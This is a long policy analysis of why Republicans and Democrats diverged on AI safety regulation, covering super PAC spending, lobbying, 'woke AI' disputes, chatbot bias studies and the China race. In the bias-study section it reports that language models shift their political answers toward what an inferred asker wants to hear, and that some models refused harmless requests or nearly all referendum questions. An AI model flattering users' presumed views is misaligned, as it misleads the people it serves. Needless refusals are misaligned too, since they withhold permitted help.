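Spending by AI super PACs can't explain positions that Republicans took before the groups existed. About three years before Leading the Future started, Republicans in the survey of state legislators also ranked companies higher as sources of advice on AI than Democrats did. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, which would mean that the dispute over regulation led to the spending.

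The timing of the new money can't rule out older forms of influence, because technology companies and their executives had been donating to candidates for decades, and politicians may have hoped for more. It also can't show whether the new money made existing positions firmer. Super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them, so a match between a member's donors and views doesn't show which came first. A proper test would compare how positions changed over time among members who received help and similar members who did not. No one appears to have published such a test yet.

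Crypto money entered campaigns one election cycle before AI money, which allows a comparison. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, supported candidates from both parties in 2024. The Senate later passed a bill on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money, by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. The spending may not have caused those votes, but the parties can clearly still agree when an industry funds both of them. Campaign spending of this kind is therefore a poor explanation of polarization.

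### Whether money deterred legislators

Deterrence could work even if super PACs changed few election results. White told WYSU that the groups' real aim was to send a message to other candidates, and Bores warned that the attacks on him would make legislators afraid to regulate. NOTUS found that Democrats worried about fundraising, which suggests that the message reached some of them.

State legislators seem to have kept trying to regulate AI. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that requires frontier developers to have safety protocols against catastrophes and to let an independent auditor check their compliance. In September, at the height of the campaign, senators of both parties negotiated over a federal law.

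The number of bills is an imperfect measure because it leaves out bills that legislators were too nervous to write. Growing public alarm about AI could also have hidden a deterrent effect. Better evidence comes from states where legislators did hold back. In Florida, the Republican House speaker cited Trump's view that AI regulation was a federal matter. In Utah, a bill modeled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won, Axios reported. Republicans in both states faced pressure from their own president, which is different from the threat of hostile ads.

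Spending records also show that Leading the Future spent nothing against Republicans in federal races, so it never carried out its threat against a Republican member of Congress. Fear of its money is more likely to have restrained Democrats than Republicans, which would have narrowed the gap between the parties.

### The alliance with Trump

Brown and colleagues note that Silicon Valley's leaders had mostly supported Democrats, and that many still do. In 2024 several of the most prominent moved their support to Trump. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July, although Horowitz said in October that he would also donate to support Kamala Harris.

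After the election, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. These gifts are weaker evidence of a political alliance than Musk's spending, because a company with government business has reasons to seek good relations with any new president. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also given to Biden's inauguration, though in smaller amounts.

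The appointments mattered more because they gave people from the industry control over policy. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become another senior AI adviser. AI-industry donors also kept giving money to benefit Trump, although he wasn't running in the election. By July 2026, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* put those contributions at $42 million, more than the industry's donors had given to benefit any candidate.

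Democrats made the alliance part of their argument. In November 2025, Senator Chris Murphy said that the AI industry controlled the White House (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Bores said his wealthy opponents were funding Trump. The industry's allies also used partisan symbols. During the 2026 campaign, a conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, warned in a Kansas ad that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI for their own benefit. Unlike the "MAGA warrior" ad, this one was a party cue. But White counted only $81,000 of AI spending in that race, and the Republican lost.

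The timing fits this explanation quite well, since Democratic confidence in AI companies fell between 2024 and 2026. Republicans and Democrats differ widely on OpenAI's reputation but not on Anthropic's, which also fits, because only OpenAI's president had become a major donor to Trump. But Anthropic has fought with the administration, so the contrast between the two companies can't be attributed to donations alone.

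The alliance explains only part of the polarization. Trump promised to cancel Biden's order before most of these technology leaders had endorsed him, so their support didn't create his position. The alliance also divides Republicans. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it represented "Big Tech". The alliance probably gave Democrats a reason to treat AI companies as opponents, and gave the companies influence over an administration that already disliked Biden's rules.

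### Party finance in Britain, Canada and Germany

A fight like the one over Bores would be illegal in Britain or Canada. The main rules at their most recent elections, and in Germany, were:

| Country | Party spending | Donations | Spending by outside groups | Paid political ads on television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general limit | Limits on gifts to candidates, none on gifts to super PACs | No limit | Allowed |
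| Britain, 2024 | £54,010 for each constituency contested | No limit, but donors must be on the electoral register or, for companies, registered and doing business in the country | About £760,000 nationwide, of which at most £17,553 in one constituency | Banned. Parties get free broadcasts. |
| Canada, 2025 | Limit based on the number of voters | Individuals only, up to C$1,750 a year to each party | About C$600,000 during the campaign | Allowed, within the spending limits |
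| Germany, 2025 | No limit | No general limit. Companies may give, and parties must promptly report gifts above €35,000. | No fixed limit | Mostly banned. Parties get airtime for election ads. |

A British party that contested all 632 seats outside Northern Ireland in 2024 could spend:

632 × £54,010 = £34.1 million

The legal limit on a British party's national campaign spending is about $45 million, at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. American AI super PACs spent $79 million in 2026, about 1.7 times that limit. Leading the Future's $37.3 million alone equals 82 percent of the limit. But the United States has about five times as many people, so the British limit is higher per person, at about 66 cents compared with 23 cents for the super PACs' spending.

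The British limit on outside groups is a closer comparison for super PAC spending. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, roughly 350 times the £17,553 that an outside group could spend in one British constituency. An American House district has about seven times as many residents, so the ratio per resident is about 50. The actual difference is larger, because British law sets a much lower limit on ads for or against a particular candidate.

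These rules explain why Britain has had no contest between AI super PACs, but not why its parties have not split over AI, since the American parties divided before their super PACs arrived. Germany's parties have not divided over frontier AI as the American parties have either, even though Germany sets no limit on donations or party spending. Spending limits might still make it harder for companies to widen a disagreement once it has begun.

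### Lobbying in Washington, London and Brussels

Companies spend money on lobbying between elections too. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, WYSU reported. Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's nearly doubled to $1.02 million. The $50.9 million covers everything the four companies want from Congress, including on taxes and export controls, so it can't measure pressure on safety rules. The figures also don't show which side a company took, although Anthropic and OpenAI have often wanted different things.

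Less is known about lobbying in Britain. The statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff, and it doesn't require anyone to report spending. Ministers publish lists of their meetings with short descriptions. The clearest public evidence is of politicians' ties to the industry. Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, and George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, joined OpenAI. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has given or pledged more than £200 million to the policy institute of Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister. Election limits don't apply to these jobs or donations. But the industry has built ties to both main parties, so neither has much reason to see AI companies as allies of the other.

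In Brussels, companies report their own estimates of lobbying costs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added these up in 2025 and put the digital industry's total, which covers much besides AI safety, at €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were developing such models, had argued against strict rules. The final act included binding duties anyway.

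### Where the companies are

The Brussels episode is some of the best evidence that strict rules are harder to support in countries with their own AI companies. It is also evidence against using that idea to explain polarization, because a shared interest in European AI companies brought together governments from across the political spectrum. France had a centrist president, Italy had a prime minister from the radical right, and Germany had a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals.

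A similar pattern appears in California and New York, where many AI companies are based. The Democratic governors who vetoed or weakened frontier safety bills there were more cautious about regulation than many of their party's legislators, as the host-country explanation predicts.

In Congress, however, both parties legislate for the same national industry. The industry's size gives every member a reason to worry about the cost of strict rules, and its money funds super PACs and lobbyists. But its size doesn't explain why Republicans give that worry more weight than Democrats do. South Korea also has large technology companies with their own AI models, and its main parties still voted together for legal obligations on the most powerful systems.

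## What studies of chatbot bias and partisan media show

Republicans used complaints about "woke" chatbots to justify rejecting Joe Biden's AI safety policy, but they kept the federal tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. The complaints did more to discredit the word "safety" than to end safety work. Partisan media spread the complaints, but they don't explain well why Britain was different. Left-wing and right-wing British newspapers also covered AI differently, yet the parties there did not split over frontier models.

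### How "safety" came to suggest censorship

Well before ChatGPT, many Republicans distrusted the "trust and safety" teams that remove posts and suspend accounts at social media companies. In October 2020 Twitter and Facebook limited the spread of a New York Post story about Biden's son Hunter, and in January 2021 both suspended Donald Trump after his supporters attacked the Capitol. After Republicans took control of the House in 2023, they investigated whether Biden's officials had pressed the companies to suppress conservative views. Two Republican-led states took a similar complaint to the Supreme Court, which ruled against them in June 2024 because they had not shown that the officials caused their injuries. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was legal.

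AI companies inherited this suspicion. In February 2024 Google's Gemini app began generating images of people, and users soon found that it changed the race of historical figures. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google paused the feature within three weeks, after critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke". Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. The same tuning was meant to prevent violent and sexually explicit images, so Google was pursuing both diversity and safety in the same product.

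On March 2, nine days after the pause, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company for documents on whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded" with companies to censor lawful speech in AI. He also wanted to interview two Google managers, according to NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024). In December 2024 his committee published a staff report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. The bipartisan House task force published its recommendations that same week, so House Republicans were cooperating on AI policy in the task force while treating it as censorship in the Judiciary Committee.

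Jordan widened the inquiry on March 13, 2025, the date the House Judiciary Committee gives for his letters to AI companies. He asked 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He did not ask about tests for dangerous capabilities.

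### The "woke AI" order and the attack on Anthropic

Trump made the complaint official in an order on July 23, 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) cites the Gemini images without naming Google. It also cites another model's output that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that AI safety researchers had applied to human extinction.

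Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order is milder than Trump's remarks at the signing, where he condemned "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)). It covers only government purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and lets companies satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models on the private market work. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objected in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained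 how to define or measure ideological bias.

In February 2026 Trump used the same vocabulary in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which was not about chatbots' political opinions. The Pentagon said it had no interest in such uses but insisted on access without limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", told most agencies to stop using its products at once, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from working with it (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026).

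A limit on autonomous weapons has much more to do with AI safety than a rule about images of the Founding Fathers does. So by 2026, "woke" could describe an AI company that restricted its technology for almost any reason the administration disliked.

### Questionnaires

Researchers mostly measure a chatbot's political slant by comparing its answers to a political questionnaire with those of voters or politicians, or by asking people to rate what it writes. Chatbots usually score left of center on the questionnaires, but recent work has made it less clear what those scores mean.

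In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican. It rose to between 85 and 93 percent for a progressive Democrat, a much smaller shift.

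The researchers also asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, and 75 percent of the time the models picked the one Democrats prefer. The models' apparent lean may therefore partly reflect an assumption about who gives questionnaires to chatbots. Anyone who asks without introducing themselves still gets answers that lean Democratic, but a Republican who mentions their politics may get quite different ones.

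In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested whether a questionnaire predicts how models respond to actual policy decisions. On a Swiss election questionnaire, the answers of 66 models generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked for a yes or no. Google's model refused nearly every time. On the questionnaire, the other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

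Musk's Grok answered no on 94 percent of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks like a bias against change rather than toward one side. The referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, so some models' training data may have included the results or the parties' recommendations. Even so, the models' questionnaire and referendum answers differ too much for a questionnaire score to represent a model's politics in general.

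### User ratings

User ratings are more relevant to the political dispute, because voters complain about what they read. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw the same slant in seven companies' models.

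Conservatives were therefore not alone in seeing a slant. But the perceived slant didn't match the companies' political reputations. It was strongest in OpenAI's models, at about four times the level of Google's, even though Google had produced the Gemini images. Models from Musk's company xAI came second, despite his campaign against "woke" AI. Hall acknowledged that perceptions are an imperfect measure, since accurate answers can look biased and inaccurate ones neutral.

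In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by a different measure, whether Americans approved of their answers. They took 200 prompts on 20 disputed issues from Reddit posts and asked 7,434 people to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve) and compared people on the conservative and liberal sides of each issue.

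| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

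One step on the five-point rating scale is worth 0.25, so even GPT's lean is only about half a step. People on the conservative side liked the default answers of Claude, Anthropic's model, best. Trump attacked Anthropic as radically left-wing that same year, although OpenAI's model had twice Claude's measured lean. His attack is therefore easier to explain by Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon than by its chatbot's politics.

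Approval of Grok was balanced between liberals and conservatives because liberals liked it less than GPT, while conservatives liked it no better. When GPT gave one paragraph to each side, both groups approved of its answers more than Grok's default answers. People liked these balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued only for their own view, which scored about 0.75. If Republicans distrusted AI companies only because of slant, the companies could apparently remove much of the problem by changing their chatbots' instructions.

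People's views of a chatbot also depend on what others tell them about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw claims that ChatGPT was biased toward the other party. Both Democrats and Republicans then became more likely to see such a bias, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Democrats, too, could evidently come to distrust chatbots if their own leaders made that accusation.

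### Whether the charge changed safety policy

Measurements of slant can't show whether complaints about it affected rules on catastrophic risk. Several politicians have given censorship or ideology as their reason for a decision about AI safety, and their statements are better evidence.

When Trump first promised to cancel Biden's AI order, at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Republicans wrote in their July 2024 platform that the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". That month, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. The bill, which was never enacted, included an amendment by Ted Cruz against federal policies that require AI to be "equitable".

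Biden's order was easier to criticize because it covered so much. It required companies to report the largest training runs, but it also had a section on equity and civil rights. *Initiative #7* (2025), by the conservative media watchdog MRC Free Speech America, lists the order among 57 "censorship initiatives" by the Biden administration. A Republican who objected to the equity section could reject the whole order, including the reporting rule.

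The clearest link is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement in June 2025 that he was turning the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the center's duties in the same statement include evaluating AI for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks and making voluntary testing agreements with companies. FedScoop judged that its main role was more or less unchanged. MRC Free Speech America complained about this continuity and wanted the institute dismantled.

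The administration made the same distinction between bias rules and tests for dangerous capabilities in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risks, while continuing to evaluate frontier models. Republican officials could therefore separate the two when they wrote policy, even if they mixed them in speeches.

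Republican state legislators already showed a dislike of binding rules in 2021 and 2022, so the dispute over chatbots can't have created it. Trump's promise also came more than two months before the Gemini images appeared. The images gave Republicans a memorable example for a position they already held. Since Republicans also wrote in their platform that Biden's order hindered innovation, censorship may have been an additional argument rather than the decisive one.

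Anger about bias can also lead to support for regulation. Josh Hawley proposed in 2019 to remove legal protection from large internet platforms unless they could prove they were politically neutral, and he is now the leading Republican supporter of government tests for frontier models. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who offered the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, accused Google a few months later of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Two senators prove little about other Republicans, and no one appears to have compared the safety votes of Republicans who complain about bias with the votes of those who don't. But the two cases show that a conservative who distrusts AI companies has at least as good a reason to support inspecting them as to oppose it.

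British ministers kept AI safety separate from disputes over bias and speech. When they renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. British conservatives have a similar quarrel over speech, but it mainly concerns the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on harmful content that a Conservative government passed and Reform UK wants to repeal, so a British politician can call that law censorship without taking a position on frontier AI.

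### What Germans and Americans wanted from AI services

Ordinary Americans also seem to have distinguished between safety and ideology. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, published in April 2025, reports a survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans from online panels. The Americans responded on March 1–6, 2024, just after Google paused Gemini's image generation, and the Germans later that month. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how important four goals were when they chose an AI service.

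The goals were accurate information, safety (preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content), fairness (reducing bias between groups), and an aspirational view of society that promotes positive values. The last goal comes closest to what critics accused Gemini of doing. The two right-hand columns show how much higher supporters of the Democrats or the German Greens rated each goal than everyone else in their country did, after accounting for ideology, age, gender, education, use of AI and attitudes to free speech.

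| Goal | Average, United States | Average, Germany | Democrats' difference | Greens' difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.04 (may be chance) | 0.30 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.16 (may be chance) | 0.31 |
| Fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.05 (may be chance) | 0.40 |
| Aspirational view | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In the United States, party clearly predicted support only for the aspirational goal. Liberals cared somewhat more than conservatives about fairness and accuracy, but ideology did not clearly predict how much Americans cared about safety. In Germany, party and ideology both predicted support for all four goals. German voters were therefore, if anything, more divided than Americans over what chatbots should do, even though Germany is a parliamentary democracy whose parties have not split over frontier AI.

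This comparison has weaknesses. The Greens are a small party with a distinctive view of online speech, and the researchers compared their supporters with those of all other parties combined. Almost half the American sample, by contrast, leaned Democratic. The party effect differed significantly between the two countries only for fairness. The survey also asked about choosing a product rather than passing a law. Still, the results make it hard to argue that American voters rejected safety along with "woke" AI in early 2024.

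### Partisan news audiences

People who share few news sources may hear entirely different accounts of AI. To measure this, researchers ask survey respondents where they stand on a left–right scale and which outlets they use. They calculate the average position of each outlet's audience, see how far it is from the average for the whole population, and give larger outlets more weight. A simple version is:

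audience polarization = √(sum of each outlet's share of use × its distance from the average²)

Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper each have 20 percent of a country's news use, with audiences 1 point to the left and right of the average. A broadcaster with an average audience has the other 60 percent. The score is √(0.2 × 1² + 0.2 × 1² + 0.6 × 0²), or about 0.63. If the broadcaster closes and its audience divides evenly between the newspapers, and each newspaper's audience stays 1 point from the average, the score rises to 1, although neither newspaper has become more partisan.

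In *How Polarized Are Online and Offline News Audiences?*, Fletcher, Cornia and Nielsen (2020) measured the polarization of news audiences in 12 countries and found it highest in the United States. In a 2025 Pew survey, more than half of Republicans but about a fifth of Democrats said they regularly got news from Fox News.

Britain resembles the imaginary country with the broadcaster. Most of its national newspapers openly favor a party or a political side, but broadcasters must by law be impartial on political controversies, and people on the left and right both use the BBC. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that about 60 percent of Britons trusted BBC News. Trust in news in general was only slightly higher in Britain than in the United States, at 35 percent compared with 30, so the larger difference seems to be that Britain has one source that many people share.

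American audiences may have become harder to measure since the 12-country study, because more Americans now follow individuals rather than news organizations. In the same 2025 report, 22 percent of Americans said they had come across the podcaster Joe Rogan discussing news in the previous week.

### How left-wing and right-wing outlets cover AI

Content studies have found political differences in coverage of AI in both countries. In *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere analyzed more than 7,500 American articles from 2019 to 2021. Liberal-leaning newspapers, such as the New York Times, were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones, such as the Wall Street Journal, largely because of worries that AI would worsen racial and gender bias. Coverage grew more negative after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in 2020.

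British outlets showed a similar pattern earlier. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six outlets, including the Guardian, the Telegraph, the Mail's website and the BBC. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to economics and geopolitics, including investment and national security, while left-leaning ones focused more on discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Across all six outlets, nearly 60 percent of articles were about companies' products and announcements.

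These two studies count against the idea that partisan coverage was enough to split the parties. The British newspapers' coverage already differed in 2018, five years before Rishi Sunak founded the safety institute, yet Labour and the Conservatives both went on to support it. But both studies predate the debate over frontier AI, and no one appears to have compared how left-wing and right-wing outlets in the two countries cover testing for catastrophic risks. Their coverage of that subject could differ more in the United States than in Britain, or hardly at all in either country.

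British newspapers also have their own reason to criticize AI companies. On February 25, 2025, left-wing and right-wing papers ran the same front-page message opposing a government plan to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners objected. The campaign was about copyright rather than safety, but it gave conservative editors an interest in regulating the industry that was unrelated to party.

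### Whether media led or followed

Partisan media can influence legislators as well as voters. Fox News reached different parts of the United States at different times after its launch in 1996, so researchers could compare otherwise similar districts. Clinton and Enamorado (2014), in *The National News Media's Effect on Congress*, found that representatives became less supportive of President Bill Clinton where the channel had arrived. British newspapers can change opinion too. Foos and Bischof (2022) studied the Merseyside boycott of the Sun, which began after the newspaper published false stories about the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster. They found that the boycott made people there less hostile to the European Union, which the Sun had attacked for years.

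On AI safety, the timing suggests that politicians mostly led and media followed. Trump connected Biden's executive order with censorship before the Gemini images gave conservative outlets their best-known example. MRC Free Speech America published its entry on the order in March 2025, after Trump had repealed it. On the Gemini images, users and commentators complained first, and Jordan's letter followed. But this led to an inquiry about speech rather than a new position on testing frontier models.

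Conservative media did not always repeat the White House's message either. In 2025 Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, used his *War Room* show to campaign against the administration-backed moratorium on state AI laws. Republican politicians who took their views from conservative media would have heard arguments for both sides. Media probably helped maintain the split by repeating the charge of censorship to voters who rarely heard it answered, much as news coverage carried party cues about climate change.

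British broadcasting rules may slow that process, but they can't keep the parties in agreement. The same rules applied when Kemi Badenoch turned the Conservatives against net zero. A broadcaster that has to report both sides of a controversy will report a party leader's attack on AI safety policy, along with a reply.

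## What documents and experiments show about the race with China

The AI race with China is unlikely to have caused the split between the parties, although Republicans often argue that safety rules would help China win. Members of both parties were already talking about the race when they cooperated on AI in 2023 and 2024. Republicans also gave other reasons when they first promised to repeal Joe Biden's AI order. The race probably makes binding rules harder to pass, because it lets politicians who dislike regulation oppose it on national security grounds.

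### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitization in the 1990s to explain why governments treat some dangers as matters of survival and others as ordinary policy problems. In their view, the treatment depends less on the size of the danger than on how people talk about it. A politician claims that something threatens the survival of the nation, or of something else the audience values, and argues that ordinary rules are too slow or weak to stop it. The politician succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would otherwise resist.

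A committee meeting in January 2026 closely fits this description. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the United States "is in an AI arms race with China", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). His committee was considering a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals, which chipmakers need. In this case, China was the threat and the environmental requirements were the ordinary rules to be set aside.

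But national security can also be an argument for safety rules. When politicians present AI itself as the threat, the exceptional measures fall on its developers. Biden used a defense law to make companies report on their largest models. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and later lifted them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on China at which members of both parties were alarmed about AI. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a superintelligent system. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

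Governments also use the word "safety" to mean different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025 and found that they share terms such as "safety" and "risk" but connect them to different ideas. The European texts describe AI as a product to certify, while the American texts describe it as a system to optimize. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If safety is defined as American leadership, rules that slow American companies can be opposed as a threat to safety.

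### The race as an argument against safety rules

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety (NIPP, 2026). In the same speech he warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were turning AI into a weapon, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The administration opened *America's AI Action Plan* that July by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration wrote that the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its lead, and it listed the repeal of Biden's order as a step already taken.

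In May 2026, Trump cited the race with China when he called off an executive order that would have set up government testing of advanced models, hours before the signing ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune (2026)). A second article in Fortune (2026) attributed the decision to lobbying by technology billionaires. Both accounts may be true, since the lobbyists could have persuaded him with the argument about China. But in June, with the race still on, he signed an order that set up a voluntary review, so he evidently did not think that every form of testing would lose the race.

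By September he was dismissing safety warnings again. Basu reported that he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins."

Some Republicans in Congress gave similar answers to NOTUS. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue" as well as an economic one. Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma complained that some Democrats cared more about climate change than about "winning the AI race". Others opposed regulation without mentioning China in the remarks NOTUS quoted. Representative Tom McClintock of California wrote that the less government was involved, the better, which is reason enough to oppose mandatory tests even without a foreign rival.

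The order of events also suggests that the race was an additional argument. Trump promised to repeal Biden's order 13 months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The 2024 Republican platform also promised the repeal, in a passage that gave other reasons and did not mention China. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day Trump repealed the order. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

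AI companies and investors had used the argument for years, and not only with Republicans. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, Transformer reported. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Democrats controlled California's legislature and governorship, so the website's backers must have expected the argument to work on Democrats too.

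### The same race, different policies

Talk of an AI race is much older than the split between the parties. Ted Cruz warned in 2016 that the United States might cede leadership in AI to China and Russia, and by January 2026 another Republican, Blake Moore of Utah, worried that such talk had become commonplace, according to Roll Call.

Democrats heard and used the same argument when they controlled the Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identified "AI nationalism" as a common theme. IBM's chief privacy officer asked senators to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The head of a smaller AI company warned them not to copy China's rules. Even so, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the hearings, proposed in September 2023 requiring developers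 of the most advanced models to get a license. Talk of a race did not stop senators from making stricter bipartisan proposals than any that Senate leaders have considered since.

A more plausible version of the explanation is that the parties draw different conclusions from the race. Republicans cite it to argue against domestic rules, while Democrats cite it to argue for export controls on chips or for government oversight. Trump's statements, the AI Action Plan and some of the replies to NOTUS support the claim about Republicans.

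The evidence for the Democratic half is mixed, because many Republicans in Congress are closer to Democrats than to their own president on chip exports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by letting companies sell some chips to China, Roll Call reported. A bill to require Congress to approve exports of advanced AI chips to China had five Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans, according to AIP's *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025). But Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, backed a bill to track exported chips because it would help in "winning the AI arms race". Bloomberg Law's *Push for AI Chips Restrictions on China Heats Up in Senate* (2025) described a resolution from senators of both parties in favor of chip controls.

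Counts of bills support the same conclusion. The figures below come from Zhang (2025), in *The 119th Congress's Emerging Legislative Blueprint on China*, and Zhang (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*. "Technology decoupling" means reducing American reliance on Chinese technology or China's access to American technology.

| Bills introduced in 2025 | Total | Republican sponsor | Democratic sponsor | Democratic share |
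|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive China provisions, January to early August | 247 | 199 | 48 | 19% |
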